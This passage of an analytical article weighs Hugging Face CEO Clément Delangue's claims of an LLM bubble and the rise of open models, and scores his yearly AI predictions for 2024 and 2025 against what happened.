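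Cursor, which makes a coding tool, is a better example for Delangue. It began by building on Anthropic's API. In *Clément Delangue on what Nvidia's open-source power grab really means* (2026), a March CNBC interview, he said the company had just released its own models, trained from an open base. He told Pomel in June that the base was Chinese, and that he knew of hundreds of similar cases that companies usually keep quiet about.

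Cursor matters because coding is a large market in which closed labs are strong. If many of the labs' biggest customers learn to replace them, the labs have little protection from competition. But Cursor's own model is an LLM, so the example supports Delangue's May remarks about LLMs behind APIs better than his November remarks about LLMs in general.

Hugging Face's figures show a lot of interest in open models, but not how much business closed labs have lost. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face CEO*, reported in August that Chinese models made up 41% of the platform's downloads. Downloads are free, though, and one company's servers can fetch the same file many times. According to Delangue, almost 30% of the Fortune 500 were using Hugging Face in March. He said they often used a big API for general work and open models where they needed something cheaper, faster or more secure. Those companies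 may be adding open models without spending less on closed ones.

Two of his warnings are in some tension. He told Pomel that an API provider would "milk you as much as possible" with its margins, and might build a competing product. A provider that could do that to customers for years would be very profitable, and perhaps worth its high valuation. If customers can leave as easily as Cursor did, the provider's margins are uncertain, but customers also have less to fear from depending on it. Delangue can hold both views if he thinks that customers who learn to train models will leave and the others won't. The size of the bubble would then depend on how many companies learn to train their own.

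Turing Post's interviewer told Delangue that Nathan Lambert, who supports open models, doubts they will catch up with closed ones any time soon. Delangue answered that people were comparing an engine with a car, because an API has tools, routing and sometimes several models behind it, while an open model is only the engine. He also said a local model could be the better choice even when less accurate, because it was private and nearly free. This argument is good for summarising medical notes at a clinic, but poor for work where a small gain in ability is worth a lot of money, such as finding a flaw in a bank's security before criminals do.

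### Has general capability stalled?

Marcus told Axios in December 2025 that the market for LLMs was facing diminishing returns. Diminishing returns in the technology would have made Delangue's case much stronger by giving specialised models time to catch up, but general models improved a great deal in 2026. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd recalled predicting that models would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of the year. They reached 94% by September.

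General models have also produced new science. On 2 December 2026, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions from the 1980s about class groups, which are objects in number theory. A team of AI agents produced the proof using an internal version of Gemini 4, Google's general model, as Radar Digital reported that month. The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided the agents, and a computer checked the main theorems.

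This is awkward for Thomas Wolf, Delangue's co-founder, who told Fortune (2025) that the AI systems of the time were unlikely to make the discoveries some labs hoped for. He said this was because models were good at finding answers but "very bad at asking great questions". The proof doesn't refute that reason, because mathematicians had posed the question decades earlier. Delangue hasn't based his argument on Wolf's doubt. He told Turing Post that Hugging Face's agent, ML Intern, had passed the company's interview test for researchers in half an hour.

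Delangue's case for specialised models could hold even if general models keep improving. A bank doesn't need a model that can prove theorems to answer questions about overdrafts, and such a model may cost too much for the job. But Pomel raised a practical problem with customising models in their conversation. By the time a company has customised one, a new commercial model comes out, and the company doesn't seem to have gained much. Delangue replied that companies also found writing their own software hard at first, but came to see its value. That is a fair answer if the skill of customising models stays useful after any one model is replaced. A company that only wants a working chatbot this year might still prefer to wait for the next release.

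Better general models could also increase demand for specialised ones. Delangue told Pomel that Hugging Face had just released a model that analyses a person's DNA on a laptop. A general agent could run that model as a tool and explain the result. Agents like ML Intern already tune small models for people who don't know how. If agents commonly used and tuned specialised models, the choice between one model and many would matter less than Delangue suggests, because most people would use both without noticing.

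### Replies to the bubble claim

Few critics have answered Delangue by name on this subject. Axios placed Marcus's comments next to his, and the investors who spoke at the same event in November 2025 objected to talk of a bubble in general.

Roelof Botha of the venture firm Sequoia Capital called "the bubble" a pejorative term. He said that AI surpassed the internet boom, mobile phones and cloud computing because it was a set of capabilities that could upend industries. Gerry Cardinale of RedBird Capital Partners, which invests in entertainment, argued that creative people had to embrace AI because it was coming anyway. Both could be right about AI's importance and Delangue could still be right about an LLM bubble, since investors can lose large sums on a technology that changes the world. Botha and Cardinale also make their living from investments of this kind.

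Some leaders of AI companies conceded more. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, told Axios that "some parts of AI are probably in a bubble" but expected the technology to justify the investment eventually. Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chairman, said there probably was a bubble and compared it with the dot-com boom, when Pets.com failed but Amazon and Google grew. If AI follows that pattern, one or two closed labs could become enormously valuable while most of their investors' other investments fail. Delangue would then have been right about the excessive investment but wrong about which kind of AI would emerge strongest.

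Andrew Ng divided the market differently in his newsletter, The Batch, in late 2025. He thought people were investing too little in the applications that companies build on models, and he also wanted more investment in computing power for inference, which means running trained models. He saw the greatest danger of a bubble in training infrastructure, because open models were gaining ground and training a model of a given ability got cheaper every year.

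Ng and Delangue would view spending on the bank's chatbot differently. If it runs on a frontier model through an API, Delangue would count the money as part of the LLM boom. Ng would see an application that needs inference, and would want more investment in it. They agree that a lab may never earn back the billions it spends on training if a good open model appears a few months later. An advantage of Ng's distinction is that nobody has to guess whether the bank will choose a large or small model, since the bank will need computing power for inference either way.

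## How Delangue's yearly predictions turned out

Delangue's remarks about a bubble are hard to score, but his yearly lists of predictions are now old enough to check. He posted six predictions for 2024 around the end of November 2023, and Turing Post's *FOD#31* covered them a week later. In a Hugging Face post on 2 December 2024 (clem, 2024), he scored those six and made six more for 2025. He doesn't appear to have published a list for 2023 or 2026, or to have scored the 2025 list.

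### The 2024 list

| Prediction for 2024 | His score | Outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hyped AI company goes bankrupt or sells for a ridiculously low price | Met | Partly met | Inflection and Adept lost their leaders and many staff to Microsoft and Amazon, but neither went bankrupt or sold itself outright |
| Open LLMs reach the level of the best closed ones | Met | Missed, narrowly | They matched the best closed models of 2023, but not those of late 2024 |
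| Big breakthroughs in video, time series, biology and chemistry | Met for video only | Met for video and biology | OpenAI's Sora for video, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 for biology |
| People talk much more about AI's cost, in money and to the environment | Met for money only | Too vague | He named no measure of how much people talk |
| A popular media product is mostly AI-generated | Met | Too vague | His example, Google's NotebookLM, is a tool that turns documents into podcast-style audio |
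| 10 million AI builders on Hugging Face, with no rise in unemployment | Not yet | Missed | He counted 7 million in December 2024 |

Delangue marked his predictions about biology and chemistry as failures, but he was too hard on himself about biology. AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, came out in May 2024, and two of the scientists behind its predecessor shared the Nobel prize in chemistry that October.

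He also admitted that his prediction about time series (measurements taken over time, such as a shop's daily sales) had not come true. In late 2023 he had told reporters that combining such data with text, for example payment records with scammers' messages, might make fraud detection ten times better.

He graded his prediction about a failing company more generously. When a start-up's founders leave for Microsoft and take most of the staff, investors' hopes for it are usually over, so the prediction was close. It was also fairly safe, since within about a week of his post, Turing Post reported rumours that Stability AI, which makes image models, might be for sale.

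### Did open models catch up?

Whether Delangue deserved his tick for the prediction about open models depends on which closed models he meant. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the leading model when he made the prediction, and several open models, including Meta's Llama 3.1, reached its 2023 level during 2024. He was therefore right if he meant the closed models available at the time of the prediction.

But "the best closed-source LLMs" more naturally means the best ones at the end of the year. By then OpenAI had released a preview of o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. Delangue's example of an open model that had caught up was QwQ, a similar model that Alibaba had released days before his post. In Alibaba's own tests, QwQ roughly matched the o1 preview, beating it at competition mathematics but trailing it on graduate-level science questions. Three days after Delangue's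 post, OpenAI replaced the preview with the full version of o1, which was stronger.

Open models have stayed a little behind ever since. According to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), an article on Hugging Face's autumn report, the leading open models now reach scores similar to those of closed models two to five months later on some tests. If a closed model scores 80% on a test in January and an open one reaches 80% in May, the lag is four months. But the closed lab may have reached 90% by then, so open models can eventually match every closed model and still always trail the best one available.

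Delangue told Turing Post in May 2026 that he thought "the gap has been shrinking", which implies that it hadn't closed in 2024. The prediction was narrowly wrong about the best models, but it has since come true for some kinds of work. 凤凰网 mentions a test of designing a web page from a single request, in which GLM 5.2 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. GLM 5.2 costs $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Fable 5.

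### The 2025 list

| Prediction for 2025 | Outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The first major public protest about AI | Too vague | Hollywood writers had already gone on strike partly over AI in 2023 |
| A big company loses at least half its market value because of AI | Arguably met | The advertising group WPP lost more than half, partly over fears about AI, but it was also losing large clients |
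| Customers pre-order at least 100,000 personal AI robots | Probably missed | Hugging Face's own robot, one of the most widely shipped, had sold almost 10,000 by May 2026 |
| China starts to lead the AI race | Missed | Chinese labs led in open models, but not at the frontier |
| Big breakthroughs in biology and chemistry | Met for biology | Researchers used AI to design complete, working genomes for viruses that infect bacteria |
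| AI's potential for economic and job growth begins to show, with 15 million AI builders on Hugging Face | Missed on builders, otherwise too vague | The platform probably had 12 or 13 million at the end of the year |

Some of these verdicts could change with a different definition. A reader who counts a strike as a labour dispute, not a protest, might say that the first major protest still hasn't happened. The start-up founder Eugenia Kuyda seemed to think it hadn't when she said in an undated Platformer interview, *This founder isn’t hiring junior engineers anymore*, that "crazy protests around jobs and AI are going to start happening".

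It is also unclear whether Delangue's biology prediction came true. The year before, he didn't count AlphaFold 3 as a big breakthrough, so he might not count the virus genomes either.

Delangue predicted that China would start to lead "as a consequence of leading the open-source AI race". China does lead that race. 龙's *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* reported that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in downloads from Hugging Face. American developers also rely on Chinese models. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026) reported that most of the American open models with over 100 billion weights released between January and July 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones.

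The consequence he predicted, that China would start to lead, has not followed yet. On 3 August 2026, Delangue told CNBC that he wouldn't be surprised if Chinese labs "start dominating at the frontier" by the end of 2026 or 2027, as Quartz (2026) reported. He would not have forecast this if they had already started to lead in 2025. China was not ahead at the start of December 2026 either, because the best open models were still months behind and the strongest closed models came from American labs.

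Usage data is the best evidence for a more generous verdict. According to 龙, the six most popular models around mid-2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, were all Chinese, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was seventh. But OpenRouter attracts customers who want to shop around, and its rankings leave out customers who buy directly from a model's developer, such as a bank that buys from Anthropic.

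Delangue's reasoning may also have a gap. He told CNBC that Chinese developers gain from sharing their work while American labs are "building in silos", but closed American labs can also study Chinese models and publish nothing in return. A Chinese lead in open models could become an overall lead if Chinese labs learn from one another faster than the closed labs learn from them.

### Forecasts about his own company

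In both lists, Delangue predicted how many AI builders Hugging Face would have. These predictions are closer to business targets than to forecasts, since the company can raise the number by improving or advertising the site, so they are weak evidence of how well he can predict AI. Quartz (2023) described 10 million users as a growth milestone Delangue was eyeing for 2024. He reported 7 million in December 2024 and 15 million in May 2026. Steady growth between those dates would have put the platform at 12 or 13 million at the end of 2025. He therefore missed both targets, but passed each within months.

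Hugging Face didn't make robots when Delangue predicted 100,000 pre-orders for personal AI robots. It bought the robot maker Pollen Robotics in April 2025 and began selling Reachy Mini, a small desktop robot that buyers assemble themselves, so its own sales now counted towards his prediction. He told Turing Post that Reachy Mini was among the most-shipped robots, but the whole market would have needed ten times Reachy Mini's sales to reach 100,000. The prediction could still be correct under a looser definition of "personal AI robot", since households buy millions of robot vacuum cleaners. Delangue expects useful, reliable humanoid robots to become normal in perhaps three to six years, or between 2029 and 2032.

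In 2026 he made two further forecasts about his platform's users. In May he told Turing Post he "wouldn't be surprised" if Hugging Face had more agent users than human users by the end of the year. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reported in August that coding agents were emerging as a direct source of traffic, but it did not compare the number of agents with the number of people.

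Any count would depend on how Hugging Face defines an agent user. If one engineer runs 20 agents on a project and each downloads a model, Hugging Face could count 20 agent users, or one human user with a lot of traffic. Agents might well make more requests than humans but have fewer accounts. Hugging Face has the records and could settle the matter in January by publishing both counts. It can also influence the result, and Delangue said it was already rewriting its documentation and tools to suit agents.

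The other forecast is about how many people will build AI, and Hugging Face would gain if it came true. In May, Delangue said that perhaps a few hundred thousand to a few million people knew how to train and tune models, and that the number might reach 100 million "at some point". In a post on X on 6 July, Delangue (2026) suggested a date, asking "100M AI builders in 2028?"

Between those two remarks he changed what he was counting. In the interview clip that accompanied the July post, he counted 15 million builders on Hugging Face, which is the number of people who use the platform. Far fewer have the skills he described in May. Counting users makes the forecast easier to meet, but it is still ambitious. The number of users grew by about 70% a year between December 2024 and May 2026, and at that pace it would be a little over 60 million at the end of 2028. To reach 100 million, it would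 have to slightly more than double every year.

Counting everyone with an account as a builder is also generous. 华尔街见闻 reported that 85.6% of the models on Hugging Face had been downloaded fewer than 200 times. Many of those may be experiments or private projects useful to their makers, but they aren't evidence that millions of people are building AI that others want.

Delangue added in the July post that AI would create "tons of jobs" if a few companies didn't monopolise it. The number of accounts can't show whether he was right, because a student who tunes a model for fun counts as much as a start-up with 50 employees.

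### How he compares with other forecasters

Benjamin Todd's October 2026 review of 18 months of AI forecasts found that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. The public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still predicted too little progress, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

Delangue's record can't be ranked against theirs, because the questions differ. Todd could check many forecasts against actual figures. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Few of Delangue's predictions include a number, and those that do are mostly about his own platform.

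He also gives no probabilities. Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gave China a 90% chance of taking the lead in 2025 would have a penalty of 0.81, while someone who gave it 30% would have a penalty of only 0.09. We can't tell from Delangue's list which of these forecasts was closer to his own. "Wouldn't be surprised" and his remark that the LLM bubble might burst in 2026 are no clearer. *Hugging Face CEO warns the massive LLM bubble could burst next year* (Gülen, 2025) reported the bubble remark as a warning.

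Delangue's numerical predictions, about builders and robots, were too high, much like those of the company leaders in Todd's review. His mistakes about open models and China look more like everyone else's. Open and Chinese models improved a great deal, but he seems to have underestimated how quickly the closed American labs would improve too.
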